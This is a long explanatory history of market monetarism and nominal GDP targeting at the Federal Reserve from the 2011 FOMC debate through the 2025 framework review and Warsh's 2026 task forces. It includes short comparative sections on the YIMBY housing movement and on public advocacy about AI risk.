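Romer's column left out two main parts of the bloggers' case. It attributed the shortfall to the recession and unusually low inflation, without accusing the Fed of causing the crisis through tight money, and it did not mention the futures market that Sumner wanted to use to steer policy. One reader commenting on The Market Monetarist's post welcoming her support, *Christina Romer comes out in support of NGDP targeting* (2011), declared the debate won but regretted that she had not used the phrase "Market Monetarism".

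Krugman simplified the idea further on 30 October in a blog post, *A Volcker Moment Indeed (Slightly Wonkish)*, which a reader quoted on Sumner's blog the same day. Krugman wrote that talk of a shortfall in nominal GDP was a more acceptable way to justify huge asset purchases and "a de facto higher inflation target". He called this a communications strategy and supported it. Sumner had proposed the target as a permanent replacement for inflation targeting, one that would sometimes require tighter money. Krugman presented it as a way to sell stimulus, which is what sceptics at the Fed suspected it was.

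### What the Fed's staff had calculated

The Fed had begun its own work on the subject before the Goldman Sachs note. In early October, three staff economists, Christopher Erceg, Michael Kiley and David López-Salido, sent the Committee a memo on alternative frameworks. Bernanke described the exercise as part of the contingency planning he had promised a couple of meetings before. In a memo dated 25 October, *Questions for Committee Discussion of Monetary Policy Frameworks*, Danker (2011) asked members under what circumstances, if any, the Fed should adopt a target for the price level or for nominal income, the staff's usual term for nominal GDP.

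Kiley presented the results on 1 November, and the transcript, the Federal Reserve's *Meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee on November 1–2, 2011*, records his talk and the debate that followed. The staff's target path started at actual spending in the last quarter of 2007 and grew each year by 2% for inflation plus the staff's estimate of growth in potential output, which they had lowered since the crisis. According to the exhibits in the Federal Reserve's *Meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee November 1-2, 2011 Presentation Materials*, the path reached $16.4 trillion a year by the third quarter of 2011. Actual spending was $15.2 trillion, about 7% less.

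Romer's gap was larger because her trend line rose faster, at 4.5% a year compared with about 3.8% for the staff's path. A line rising at her rate from the same starting point reaches $16.8 trillion, which makes the gap nearly 10%. Kiley said that simply extending the old trend would give 10 or 11%. Narayana Kocherlakota, president of the Minneapolis Fed, was concerned that the Fed would have to tell the public it did not feel responsible for about four percentage points of what they regarded as the shortfall. He could not explain why in his speeches, because the staff's estimates of potential output were confidential.

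The staff then simulated several policies in the Fed's main model of the US economy. The table gives the results for the end of 2015.

| Policy | Fed's interest rate | Unemployment | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff forecast under the existing approach | 2.1% | 6.6% | 1.5% |
| Taylor rule that adjusts slowly | 1.9% | 5.6% | 2.6% |
| Nominal GDP target | 1.3% | 5.6% | 2.1% |
| Best available policy, if the Fed can bind itself | 0.3% | 5.5% | 2.1% |

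The nominal GDP target did almost as well on unemployment and inflation as the best available policy. Under this target, the Fed would keep its interest rate near zero until unemployment fell below 7%. The slowly adjusting Taylor rule cut unemployment just as much but led to higher inflation. A strict price-level target did badly in two of the models, because prices were not far below their target path and the rule does not respond to unemployment.

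Through the end of 2013, the Fed's interest rate is the same in the simulation with the target as in the staff forecast, yet unemployment at that point is 7.6% with the target and 8.1% without it. The whole half-point reduction therefore comes from people's beliefs about what the Fed will do in later years. Kiley told the Committee that credibility was central to every approach he had examined, and that the public might doubt a promise reaching five or more years ahead.

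He also tested the target in a second, deeper recession. Under the Fed's usual behaviour, unemployment peaked at 11.7% and prices began to fall. With a nominal GDP target, unemployment peaked at 11.1% and inflation stayed positive. By the end of 2015 unemployment was 6.3% instead of 8.3%. But inflation passed 3% in 2018, which the Fed would have to tolerate for the plan to work.

### The argument in the Committee

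Evans was the warmest supporter. He described two possible explanations for the slow recovery. In one, the economy had suffered lasting damage that monetary policy could not repair, and more stimulus would bring back the inflation of the 1970s. In the other, the economy was in a liquidity trap, and too little stimulus risked a repeat of the 1930s. He thought the evidence strongly favoured the second, and asked colleagues to "put me down as being sympathetic to nominal GDP targeting", adding that he was not supposed to say so. Because he might be wrong, he wanted the Fed to promise low rates while unemployment stayed high, but to end the promise if inflation passed about 3%. He also wanted to prepare for a nominal GDP target in case this policy failed.

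Eric Rosengren of the Boston Fed would consider a nominal GDP target if the Fed needed to signal a change of regime forcefully. He preferred it to a price-level target because it was easier to explain and covered both of the Fed's goals, stable prices and high employment. Sarah Bloom Raskin, a Fed governor, said the Fed would be remiss not to consider a nominal GDP target if better communication could solve the credibility problem.

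Others wanted to hold the policy in reserve. Sandra Pianalto of the Cleveland Fed thought it the best option for an extreme event, such as a new recession or a serious risk of deflation, because it would provide much more stimulus while showing commitment to both goals. Elizabeth Duke, another governor, also wanted to save it for a recession bad enough to justify the risk. Janet Yellen, then the Fed's vice chair, liked the results in principle but worried about the length of the commitment. In the deep-recession simulation, the Fed had to overshoot its path and then tighten, which caused a mild recession in 2024, and the economy did not settle until about 2030. She compared the policy to a figure skater's triple jump and said that no champion would try a new routine at the Olympics. She wanted years of preparation and public consultation first, as in Canada.

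The opponents had different objections. James Bullard of the St. Louis Fed expected the announcement to have little effect. For decades the Fed had assured investors that it would raise rates in time to hold down inflation, so he thought they would believe in a new policy only when they saw the Fed keep rates at zero even though its usual rule called for an increase. That was years away, and he preferred to buy bonds at once. Charles Plosser of the Philadelphia Fed did not believe that, after an overshoot, the Fed would push inflation down to 1% to get back to its path.

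Plosser and Bullard also distrusted the starting point, late 2007, because it was close to the peak of the housing bubble. A path drawn from there would commit the Fed to restoring a level of spending that they doubted the economy could sustain. New data in August had led the staff to revise their estimates of potential output, and Yellen thought the Fed would have to move its path every time that happened, which the public would see as shifting the goalposts.

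Goldman Sachs's economists had claimed the opposite, that mistakes about potential output did not matter much. How much they matter depends on whether the path is fixed. If the Fed keeps to 4.5% growth and potential output grows by only 1.5% a year, inflation settles at 3%. Under Romer's version, the Fed accepts that inflation so that it can make a simple promise, while under the staff's version it can change the path to protect its 2% inflation goal.

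John Williams of the San Francisco Fed said that several kinds of well-designed rules performed about equally well in normal times, so the choice depended on communication and on the unusual state of the economy. He thought a nominal GDP target would cause confusion, because investors and the Fed cared about prices and output separately, and that combining them could weaken the public's confidence in low inflation. William Dudley of the New York Fed complained that the target treated 5% growth with no inflation as equal to 5% inflation with no growth, when the first would be terrific and the second horrible. Sumner cites the second case in favor of the target, because he thinks a central bank should not try to offset a supply shock.

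Jeffrey Lacker of the Richmond Fed applied what he called his brother-in-law test to nominal GDP targeting. His brother-in-law, a doctor, has to enter an inflation rate in his retirement software. Under a nominal GDP target, he would have to forecast real growth to work out that rate, and would end up calling Lacker to ask.

Esther George, attending for the first time as president of the Kansas City Fed, suspected that the case for a new framework was really a case for more stimulus. She also objected to steering by one or two variables after the financial crisis had shown the need to watch many more. Plosser and Lacker warned that a switch would look like an opportunistic excuse to raise inflation, which was roughly why Krugman had recommended it two days earlier.

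### Whose names came up

Bernanke told members he was sure many of them had seen some of the commentary on nominal GDP targets, but Romer was the only commentator he named. He credited her with the point that the target could count as a change of regime and so move expectations more than a gradual step would, but he added that big changes are also dangerous. At the end of the discussion, he said her column had used the wrong example, Volcker's change in 1979, because people took a long time to believe the Fed and a long recession followed. Roosevelt's departure from the gold standard in 1933, he said, changed prices almost overnight. He thought the Committee had not really explored why some changes of regime work so fast.

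Evans spoke of a "growing clamor" among outside experts for more aggressive action and listed Romer, the Columbia economist Michael Woodford, the Harvard economist Kenneth Rogoff and the staff at Goldman Sachs. Their proposals differed, and Evans reported that Rogoff had suggested allowing inflation of 4 to 6%. Yellen mentioned that prominent economists had recently urged the Fed to consider a nominal GDP target, but she did not name them.

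Richard Fisher of the Dallas Fed also cited well-known economists, but against the idea. He had read Romer's column and said that all he got out of it was "Be bold". He pointed out that Volcker, whom the column praised, was pushing back against Rogoff's ideas. He also said that Martin Feldstein, a Harvard economist who had supported nominal GDP targeting in the past, had told him he was completely against it for now, because the Fed's commitment to price stability was not yet credible enough. Fisher added that, as far as he knew, no central bank had ever tried the target. He suggested circulating the staff's work among academics and spending perhaps six months on it.

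The discussion of frameworks fills about ninety pages of the transcript, and nobody in it mentioned Sumner, Beckworth, market monetarism or any blog. Krugman's name came up once, when Evans cited his academic work on liquidity traps. Kiley traced the target to James Tobin and James Meade in the late 1970s and to Feldstein and Mankiw in the 1980s. From this meeting alone, the target would have looked like an old academic proposal that Romer and Goldman Sachs had recently revived.

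Bernanke concluded that he had not heard much enthusiasm for adopting the target soon. He asked for work on a statement of the Fed's principles and for more thought about conditions for raising rates, and versions of both later became policy. The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2011), published three weeks later, reported that simulations favoured the target in principle, along with the doubts about credibility and about choosing the right level. Participants agreed that changing the framework "would not be advisable" under present circumstances. The minutes name no outside economist in their account of the discussion.

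### Woodford at Jackson Hole

Ten months later Woodford, a leading theorist of the New Keynesian school, whose models the Fed's staff used, gave the idea its most academic endorsement yet. At the Fed's annual conference in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, he presented *Methods of policy accommodation at the interest-rate lower bound* (Woodford, 2012), which proposed that the Fed keep its interest rate at the lower bound for as long as nominal GDP stayed below a target path. This was the path on which the Fed would have kept nominal GDP since late 2008 if it had been able to cut its rate below zero. Woodford wanted to replace promises tied to a date, such as the Fed's pledge at the time to keep rates low through 2014, with a promise tied to the recovery of nominal GDP.

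Woodford described this as a criterion "proposed by Romer (2011) among others". He named only Romer, whose column had linked to Sumner without naming him. This may not have been a slight, since economists usually cite the version their readers will recognise, but it gave later readers little reason to look for the blogs. The bloggers didn't seem to mind. Woolsey (2012), in *Woodford at Jackson Hole*, found the paper "very heartening", and Sumner titled his post *Woodford!!!*.

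McCallum, whom Sumner had singled out for credit, learned of Woodford's support from the newspapers. McCallum (2013) welcomed the interest but preferred that spending grow steadily at about 5% a year from then on, without trying to return to an old path. He calculated that a path rising 5% a year from the third quarter of 2008 would have put spending about 15% above its actual level by then.

The argument also continued among academics, despite Woodford's standing. In *Woodford at Jackson Hole*, John Cochrane (2012) thought that the proposals at the conference all aimed to raise expected inflation. He replied that in most versions of the Phillips curve, the supposed trade-off between inflation and unemployment, a rise in expected inflation brings more inflation and, if anything, less output. Contrary to the market monetarists' most basic claim, he did not think that tight money was the problem.

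### Housing: economists and the White House

Housing reformers had an easier time with eminent economists, because most who studied zoning already thought that it raised prices. But the reformers lacked an estimate large enough to make zoning look like a national problem rather than a local one. Chang-Tai Hsieh of the University of Chicago and Enrico Moretti of Berkeley supplied one in *Why Do Cities Matter?*, a 2015 working paper on 220 American metropolitan areas. They argued that workers produce more in places such as New York and the San Francisco Bay Area, but that tight limits on building keep many people from moving there. They estimated that relaxing the limits in New York, San Francisco and San Jose to the level of the median city would raise American GDP by 9.5%. In the version published in 2019, *Housing Constraints and Spatial Misallocation*, they estimated that the constraints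 had lowered US growth between 1964 and 2009 by 36%.

In 2021 Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University who favours deregulation, noticed that the income gains reported in Hsieh and Moretti's 2019 paper did not follow from its own growth rates and should have been several times larger. Hsieh and Moretti acknowledged the mistake. Brian Greaney, another economist, then argued that they had also solved their model incorrectly, and that a correct solution gives a far smaller effect. The dispute concerns the national total and does not affect the evidence that strict zoning raises local house prices, but officials and journalists had been quoting the large national estimate for years.

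The White House took up the cause while the estimate was new. In January 2016 President Obama urged the country's mayors to remove rules that stood in the way of new housing, and in September his administration published the *Housing Development Toolkit*. Much of its advice matched what YIMBY bloggers wanted. It advised cities to end parking requirements, allow backyard homes, zone for apartments and let builders go ahead without case-by-case approval if their plans met the rules. It also recommended policies that free-market YIMBYs tend to dislike, such as requiring developers to include cheaper homes. The text used the activists' slogan, praising local leaders for saying "yes, in our backyard". Local campaigners could cite the toolkit at hearings, but the federal government does not write zoning codes, so cities did not have to follow it. The administration also had only four months left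 in office.

### AI risk: a book and two open letters

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (Oxford University Press, 2014) helped the case for taking AI risk seriously in some of the ways that Romer's column had helped the case for nominal GDP targeting. Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher, set out at length and in academic prose arguments that readers had until then found mostly in online essays. Unlike Romer, he openly discussed his forerunners, including Yudkowsky. Elon Musk recommended the book on Twitter in August 2014 and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Bill Gates said the following January that he was also concerned about superintelligence. Neither was an expert in AI, and many researchers in the field remained dismissive.

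The endorsers whom governments took most seriously came forward in 2023, after ChatGPT had made AI familiar. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The institute wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not pause. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, as well as Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. No leading laboratory announced a pause, and Musk launched a new AI company that summer.

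In May the Center for AI Safety published the second letter, a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio signed again, as did Geoffrey Hinton, who had shared the Turing Award with him and had just left Google to speak freely. The heads of the three leading AI companies at the time, Sam Altman (OpenAI), Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind) and Dario Amodei (Anthropic), signed too. They could all agree because the sentence gave no argument and proposed no measure. Critics suspected the company heads of advertising the power of their own products, which nobody had reason to suspect of Romer. Six months later the British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit.

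Yudkowsky had refused to sign the March letter because, he wrote in *Time* magazine, it understated the danger and asked for too little. He called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs. Sumner had been delighted when famous economists took up part of his programme, but Yudkowsky thought the part of his own programme that AI experts had taken up would not save anyone.

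## What the Federal Reserve adopted and later dropped

Ben Bernanke closed the November 2011 debate by asking for a statement of the Fed's principles and clearer conditions for raising interest rates. Both became policy in 2012. In January the FOMC published its first statement of longer-run goals and committed itself to 2% inflation. It set no numerical goal for employment because it thought the highest sustainable level depended mainly on things monetary policy cannot change. David Beckworth, who tells this history in the Mercatus Center's *The Fed's 2024–25 Framework Review*, treats the inflation goal as the outcome of a debate that had run inside the Fed since the mid-1990s.

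The Fed's new public commitment to 2% inflation complicated matters for market monetarists. Over the following years, the Fed adopted parts of their programme only as additions to that goal.

### Thresholds in place of a path

On 13 September 2012, two weeks after Michael Woodford's paper at Jackson Hole, the Committee began buying $40 billion of mortgage-backed bonds a month. It had announced a total for each earlier programme, but this time it promised to keep buying until the outlook for jobs improved substantially, provided that prices stayed stable. It also expected to keep policy loose for a considerable time after the recovery strengthened.

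In December the Committee added purchases of $45 billion a month in longer-term government bonds. It had been saying that it did not expect to raise its interest rate before mid-2015, and it now replaced that date with economic conditions. It would keep the rate near zero at least as long as unemployment stayed above 6.5%, it forecast inflation of no more than 2.5% one to two years ahead, and people's longer-term inflation expectations stayed steady. Charles Evans of the Chicago Fed had campaigned for a similar promise with a higher limit on inflation.

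Like an NGDP path, the thresholds tied future interest rates to the state of the economy, so bad news automatically made investors expect low rates for longer. But the thresholds took no account of past shortfalls. If spending were still 10% below its old path when unemployment reached 6.5%, the Fed's promise would lapse, while a central bank with a level target would still have to make up the 10%. A jump in oil prices that pushed forecast inflation above 2.5% would also have released the Fed from its promise, even if total spending had not changed, whereas an NGDP target would have stayed in force.

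Unemployment fell faster than the Committee had expected, partly because people left the labour force. In March 2014, with unemployment at 6.7%, the Committee dropped the thresholds and said it would look at a wide range of information. It ended the bond purchases that October and first raised its interest rate in December 2015, when unemployment was 5%. It had therefore kept rates near zero for longer than the thresholds required, and for longer than in the staff's 2011 simulation of an NGDP target, in which the rate reached 1.3% by the end of 2015.

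Even so, spending never returned to its old path. In 2014, Money and Banking's *Rethinking the Fed's Inflation Framework* calculated that a return would take roughly 10% nominal growth for three years, which it described as implausible. Market monetarists could argue that the long period of near-zero interest rates was a sign of tight money, as they had said of 2008, while sceptics could argue that it showed how little a central bank can do at the lower bound. The episode cannot settle which view is right because the Fed never promised to restore the path.

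### The British review

The idea came closer to a formal government decision in Britain. On 11 December 2012, the day before the Fed announced its thresholds, Mark Carney gave a speech in Toronto. He was governor of the Bank of Canada, and the British government had just named him the next governor of the Bank of England. He said that a central bank that had tried thresholds and still needed more stimulus might have to change its framework. An NGDP level target could then be more powerful than thresholds because it would require the bank to make up for past misses. Canada, where the policy rate was 1%, did not need such a change.

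Britain seemed a better candidate for an NGDP target. Inflation had been above the Bank of England's 2% target for three years while output barely grew, and an NGDP target would have directed the Bank's attention to weak spending. George Osborne, the finance minister, welcomed a debate. The change was also legally easier than in the United States because the British Treasury sets the Bank's target each year, so advocates had to persuade one minister instead of a committee of central bankers.

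Carney was more guarded before a parliamentary committee in February 2013, saying that inflation targeting had served well and that the case for replacing it would have to be very strong. In its review of the Bank's remit, published with the March budget, the Treasury considered NGDP targets but kept the 2% inflation target. It cited the risk of unsettling people's expectations and the problems of late and heavily revised data. It did ask the Bank to consider thresholds like the Fed's.

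In August 2013 the Bank of England, by then under Carney, promised not to raise its interest rate from 0.5% at least until unemployment fell to 7%. It could act earlier if inflation forecasts, inflation expectations or financial stability gave cause for concern. The Bank expected unemployment to take about three years to fall that far, but it was close to 7% within six months, and in February 2014 the Bank replaced the promise with looser guidance. In both the United States and Britain, a discussion about restoring lost spending had led to a temporary promise about unemployment.

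### Average inflation targeting

Inflation then stayed below the Fed's goal for most of the decade. According to Money and Banking, US prices had closely followed a path of 2% annual growth from 1995 to 2007, but just before the pandemic they were roughly 4% below it. Officials worried that with inflation and interest rates this low, even a mild recession would push rates back to zero.

At an event held by Brookings (2017), a Washington think tank, Jeffrey Frankel was assigned to argue for NGDP targeting, Olivier Blanchard for a higher inflation target and John Williams for a price-level target. Williams had opposed NGDP targeting at the 2011 meeting. Bernanke had proposed a compromise in 2017, under which the Fed would target inflation in normal times and switch to a price-level target only at the lower bound.

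In August 2020, after its first public review of its strategy, the Committee adopted flexible average inflation targeting, under which it would seek inflation that "averages 2 percent over time". After inflation had run persistently below 2%, the Committee would probably aim for inflation moderately above 2% for some time. It also decided to respond to "shortfalls" from maximum employment, rather than limit "deviations" in either direction as before.

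The first change relied on people expecting higher inflation, as a level target does at the lower bound, but the Fed would make up only for inflation that had been too low. The table compares the two policies in four imaginary years. It assumes the economy can grow 2% a year, so with 2% inflation, a level target for spending rises 4% a year.

| What happens in year one | Growth in spending | What the 2020 policy would make up | Growth in spending a level target requires in year two |
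|---|---|---|---|
| Weak demand: 1% inflation, 1% real growth | 2.0% | One point of inflation, if the weakness persisted | 6.0% |
| Excess demand: 4% inflation, 3% real growth | 7.1% | Nothing | 1.0% |
| Supply shock: 4% inflation, no real growth | 4.0% | Nothing | 4.0% |
| Productivity boom: 1% inflation, 3% real growth | 4.0% | One point of inflation, if it persisted | 4.0% |

The Fed's 2020 policy and a target for the level of spending call for the same response to a supply shock, and both call for extra stimulus after a slump. After a boom in demand, the 2020 policy would bring inflation back to 2% and leave prices permanently higher, whereas a level target would require a year of very slow spending growth. In a productivity boom, the 2020 policy calls for more stimulus than a level target does because inflation is low, even though spending is where a market monetarist would want it.

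Making up only for inflation that is too low also pushes average inflation above the 2% goal. Two years of 1% inflation followed by two years of 3% average 2%. But two years of 4% followed by two years of 2% average 3%, and the Fed had not promised to offset the excess. Carola Binder, an economist at the University of Texas, points out in *Post-pandemic Inflation and Improving FAIT with Nominal GDP Level Targeting* (2024) that this makes it very hard for households to forecast long-run prices.

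The Committee also did not specify the period over which it would average inflation. Counting from 1995 left a 4% gap to close, which would take about eight years of 2.5% inflation, while counting from 2020 left nothing to make up. Each member could choose the period, and Binder cites a Reuters headline of the time about policymakers doing "their own math".

### The inflation of 2021 and 2022

The Committee had designed the policy for low inflation, but within a year it faced high inflation. Consumer price inflation peaked at 9.0% in June 2022, the highest in four decades. The Fed had cut its interest rate nearly to zero in March 2020 and kept it there until March 2022, as Brookings' *What lessons from the inflation of the 2020s* recounts. It then raised the rate by 5.25 percentage points in 16 months.

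In *The Fed gives up*, a 2025 newsletter post, Scott Sumner calculated that between December 2019 and December 2024 inflation averaged 3.65% a year and nominal GDP grew by 6.27% a year, compared with an earlier trend of 4%. Compounded over five years, these rates left prices about 8% above a 2% path starting in December 2019, and nominal GDP about 11% above a 4% path. The overshoot in nominal GDP was slightly larger than the shortfall of about 10% that Christina Romer had asked the Fed to repair in 2011.

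The overshoot in prices looks smaller if the path starts earlier, in 1995. Prices were about 4% below that path when the pandemic began, so the first part of the surge only closed the gap. They were about 4% above it by the end of 2024 and, according to Money and Banking, 5.4% above it by May 2026.

### The dispute over the 2020 policy

Critics blame the design of the policy. In the Mercatus Center brief, Beckworth argues that ignoring overshoots and reacting only to employment shortfalls gave policy a natural bias towards inflation. He cites several economists who reached related conclusions. Charles Plosser, who had opposed NGDP targeting as a Fed official in 2011, and Mickey Levy argued that the new framework had stopped the Fed from raising rates ahead of inflation. Michael Kiley, who had presented the staff's simulations at that 2011 meeting, found that one-sided policies like this can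 worsen the business cycle and even lead to more employment shortfalls.

The best evidence for their view is how the Committee put the framework into practice in September 2020. It promised to keep its rate near zero until employment had reached its maximum and inflation had risen to 2% and was on course to go moderately above it. A high inflation forecast would have been enough to end the promise under the 2012 thresholds, but the 2020 wording required employment to recover as well. Inflation passed 2% in the spring of 2021, when unemployment was about 6%, and the Fed waited until March 2022 to raise its rate. The promise gave the Fed a reason to wait, though the Committee could have broken it if sufficiently worried.

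Fed officials deny that the framework mattered much. Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chairman, said in *Monetary Policy and the Fed's Framework Review* (2025) that the Fed, like most other central banks and private analysts, had believed until the end of 2021 that inflation would soon subside. He said the idea of a deliberate, moderate overshoot had "proved irrelevant" because the inflation that arrived was neither. Leduc, Paulson and colleagues, all Fed economists, add in *A Roadmap for the Federal Reserve's 2025 Review* (2025) that nothing in the 2020 statement prevented a forceful response, and that inflation also surged in most other economies, under a variety of frameworks.

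The international comparison is strong evidence that the framework did not cause most of the inflation, but weaker evidence that it did no harm. A supply shock changes how spending divides between prices and output, but it does not by itself add 11% to spending. Government relief payments and low interest rates did much of that, and a central bank can act against both. One of the Fed staff papers that Leduc and colleagues summarise also found that reacting only to employment shortfalls, as the framework prescribed, adds modestly to inflation in normal times and can bring rapid increases when the economy runs into supply limits.

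Much of the disagreement is about what officials could have known in 2021. If they misjudged inflation because everyone did, another framework might have led to the same mistake. Beckworth replies that forecasters who expected inflation to fade were already predicting too much spending. By his account, the consensus forecasts published each month in 2021 showed nominal GDP rising above its pre-pandemic trend by the end of that year, and a Fed following them would probably have begun to tighten in late spring or early summer, about nine months before it did. Beckworth is a leading advocate of the target, and nobody can know whether the Committee would have followed the rule. But his reconstruction relies on forecasts that were available at the time and that the Fed's framework gave it little reason to use.

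Sumner thinks the Fed never carried out the policy it had announced. He calls the 2020 plan excellent and similar to level targeting, and argues that inflation would have averaged about 2% if the Fed had followed it. He is treating the plan as a promise to average 2%, although the Committee had said only what it would do after inflation ran too low. Later in the same post he also blames the one-sided design, so he differs from the critics mainly in his remedy, which was to keep the average and make the Fed correct overshoots as well.

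The years after 2020 tested a diluted version of market monetarist ideas. Money and Banking points out that no central bank has yet operated a fully specified policy of making up for past misses of its target. But by 2022 the public had seen average inflation targeting followed by the worst inflation in forty years, and few people outside economics would distinguish it from stricter policies of the same kind.

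### The 2025 review

The Fed had committed to reviewing its strategy roughly every five years, so the market monetarists knew when their next chance would come. They were also better organised than in 2009. Beckworth and Sumner now worked with the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, which commissioned seven briefs for the review and collected them in *Federal Reserve Framework Review*. Sumner and Beckworth each made the general case. Evan Koenig wrote about financial stability, Peter Ireland proposed controlling the money supply to keep spending on target, and George Selgin answered the Swedish economist Lars Svensson's claim that average inflation targeting was better. Robert Hetzel argued for following a rule in the manner of the Fed under Volcker and Greenspan.

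Beckworth listed seven qualities a framework should have, among them symmetry, ease of communication and the ability to ignore supply shocks, and argued that NGDP level targeting has them all. He did not expect the Fed to adopt the whole plan, but asked it to treat the target as a benchmark and move toward it. Binder made the most modest proposal, which was for the Fed to keep average inflation targeting and promise to correct overshoots too. This would work much like a level target for spending, and since it would lower average inflation, nobody could accuse the Fed of changing the rules to excuse its record.

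Binder also explained why it would be harder to win support for the proposal than in 2019, when she had thought the time was right. People paid little attention to inflation then. At the end of 2023, inflation was back down to 3.1% and unemployment was only 3.7%, but consumer sentiment was as low as in mid-2009, when unemployment was 9.5%. She expected both the public and Congress to distrust any sign that the Fed cared less about prices.

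Other outsiders wanted the Fed to return to its pre-2020 approach. Brookings' *The Fed does listen* reports that William English and Brian Sack, two former Fed staff economists, recommended traditional inflation targeting because they thought the 2020 promise was too vague to shape anyone's expectations. Christina Romer, who in 2011 had urged the Fed to be bolder, said at a Brookings panel in June 2024 that the 2020 framework had barely recognised that very high inflation could happen.

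The Committee discussed the review at five consecutive meetings, from January to July 2025, drawing on ten Fed staff papers. One paper weakened the original case for average inflation targeting. It found that making up for low inflation improves results when interest rates are at their lower bound, but that a Fed with an ordinary inflation target can get nearly the same benefit from well-designed promises about future rates. The advantage also shrinks as interest rates rise further above zero, as they had by then.

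Powell announced the result at Jackson Hole on 22 August 2025. The changes appear below.

| Subject | 2020 statement | 2025 statement |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | The Fed expects to hit it more often than in the past | The strategy suits "a broad range of economic conditions" |
| Inflation | An average of 2% over time, with an overshoot after long undershoots | 2%, with no averaging and no making up |
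| Employment | The Fed responds to "shortfalls" from the maximum | Employment may at times exceed estimates of the maximum without endangering stable prices |
| Goals in conflict | The Fed weighs employment "shortfalls" against inflation "deviations" | The Fed takes a "balanced approach" |

The Fed therefore removed the one-sidedness that nearly all the critics disliked. It also dropped the principle of making up for past misses, the part closest to the bloggers' proposal. Sumner welcomed the new symmetry but thought the Fed had "thrown out the baby with the bathwater". He wrote that nothing in the new framework would deal with what went wrong in 2008 and 2009. Employ America (2025), a group that campaigns for full employment, regretted the loss of the word "shortfalls", which it credited with much of the rapid recovery from the 2020 recession.

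The policy formally lasted five years, but by Beckworth's account the Fed had in effect abandoned it in early 2022, when it began to put fighting inflation above everything else. No law required the Fed to keep the policy, so the Committee could withdraw it as easily as it had adopted it. Bernanke had consulted Congress extensively before announcing the inflation goal in 2012, but his successors consulted it less in 2020. No influential outside group had a stake in defending the policy.

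### Warsh's task forces

Kevin Warsh, a former Fed governor and longtime critic of its bond purchases, succeeded Powell on 22 May 2026. On 17 June he announced five task forces, on communications, the Fed's balance sheet, economic data, productivity and jobs, and inflation. *Les cinq travaux de Warsh* (2026), from the French economic research institute OFCE, infers that Warsh is unconvinced by how the Fed has long thought about monetary policy. Outsiders lead all five groups with help from Fed staff, whereas the Fed ran its earlier reviews largely from within.

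The group on inflation is the one that could reopen the question of targets. The Federal Reserve's *Inflation Frameworks* (2026) names its leaders as Greg Mankiw of Harvard, the Nobel laureate Thomas Sargent, and William White, a former adviser at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. In 1994, Mankiw and Robert Hall argued that a nominal income target spares a central bank from separating changes in prices from changes in output as they happen. Beckworth put one of their articles on a reading list for his blog readers in 2009. Mankiw therefore knows the proposal well, but he has not said that he will recommend it.

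Warsh asked the group to "weigh the full range of ideas for delivering price stability", which could include level targets. But he ruled out any change to the 2% goal until the Fed has shown it can meet that goal. The task forces also have no decision-making power. Reuters expects their most important recommendations to need approval from Warsh's colleagues, and notes that the Fed has usually sought broad consensus before fundamental changes.

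Warsh hoped most of the groups would finish by the end of 2026, according to Reuters' *Fed's Warsh flags new tasks forces to study Fed operations* (2026). The group on productivity and jobs was still holding a conference, opened by Warsh (2026), in mid-November. By early December, none of the five groups had published recommendations.

Most outside advice to the task forces has favored approaches other than level targets. In *A Reform Roadmap for the Fed's Task Forces* (2026), Jai Kedia of the libertarian Cato Institute says the task forces amount to the review the Fed should have held in 2025. He wants the Fed to publish a formula linking its interest rate to economic data and explain any departure from it to Congress. The choice of formula matters less to him, because Cato's comparison found that the common ones perform about equally well. He suggests later basing the inflation target on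 productivity growth, so that prices could fall as production became cheaper. An NGDP target would allow something similar in a productivity boom.

Money and Banking recommends a clear 2% inflation target. It would allow the Fed to make up for past misses, whether above or below the target, only in exceptional circumstances and over a stated period. Its writers doubt that the public would believe a promise covering a longer period. They also distrust price indexes as a guide over decades, because errors in the indexes grow when a supply shock disrupts relative prices.

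The state of the economy also makes any promise to correct past misses unattractive. Inflation was about 3.5% in November 2026 and the Fed was raising rates (Sahm 2026, *Work to Do*). John Williams, by then president of the New York Fed, did not expect inflation to return to 2% until 2028. Bringing prices back to the path that starts in 1995 would take more than five years of 1% inflation. An advocate of level targeting would more likely propose starting a new path, but that would excuse the overshoot that the rule exists to prevent.

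On 4 December 2026 Beckworth replied to the hedge fund manager Bill Ackman's call for a 3% inflation target. In *Time to Give Up on the 2% Inflation Target?* (2026), he defended the 2% goal, arguing that abandoning it would ruin the Fed's credibility and that voters punish politicians for inflation. As evidence that the Fed could still succeed, he cited what he called his favourite forecast of stability, expected nominal GDP growth five to ten years ahead, which was holding steady.

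## How housing advocates organised and moved decisions to the states

American housing advocates sought laws, whereas market monetarists had won, at most, a policy that the Federal Reserve's committee could withdraw. The advocates built organisations that draft bills, lobby for them and sue cities that ignore the resulting laws. They went from one woman's letters to a paid lobby in California's capital in about three years, and took another eight to pass the law they had wanted most.

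### From letters to a lobby

Sonja Trauss started her Renters Federation in 2014 because she was sure that people who wanted more building existed but had never met. In SPUR's *Member Profile* (2015), she recalled asking a developer whether "an organization of crazy people for development" would help, and he said yes. She told Grist that she and four friends were already making speeches about housing at the bar and might as well make them at the planning commission, where they could do some good.

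Letters and speeches could help one project at a time, but a city was free to disregard them. *The Activist Group Suing the Suburbs for Bigger Buildings* (Clark, 2015) reported that Trauss sued Lafayette, a wealthy suburb east of San Francisco, in December 2015, after a plan for 315 apartments there had shrunk to 44 houses. The suit relied on the Housing Accountability Act, a largely forgotten 1982 state law that stops cities from rejecting a housing project, or cutting its density, without specific health or safety grounds.

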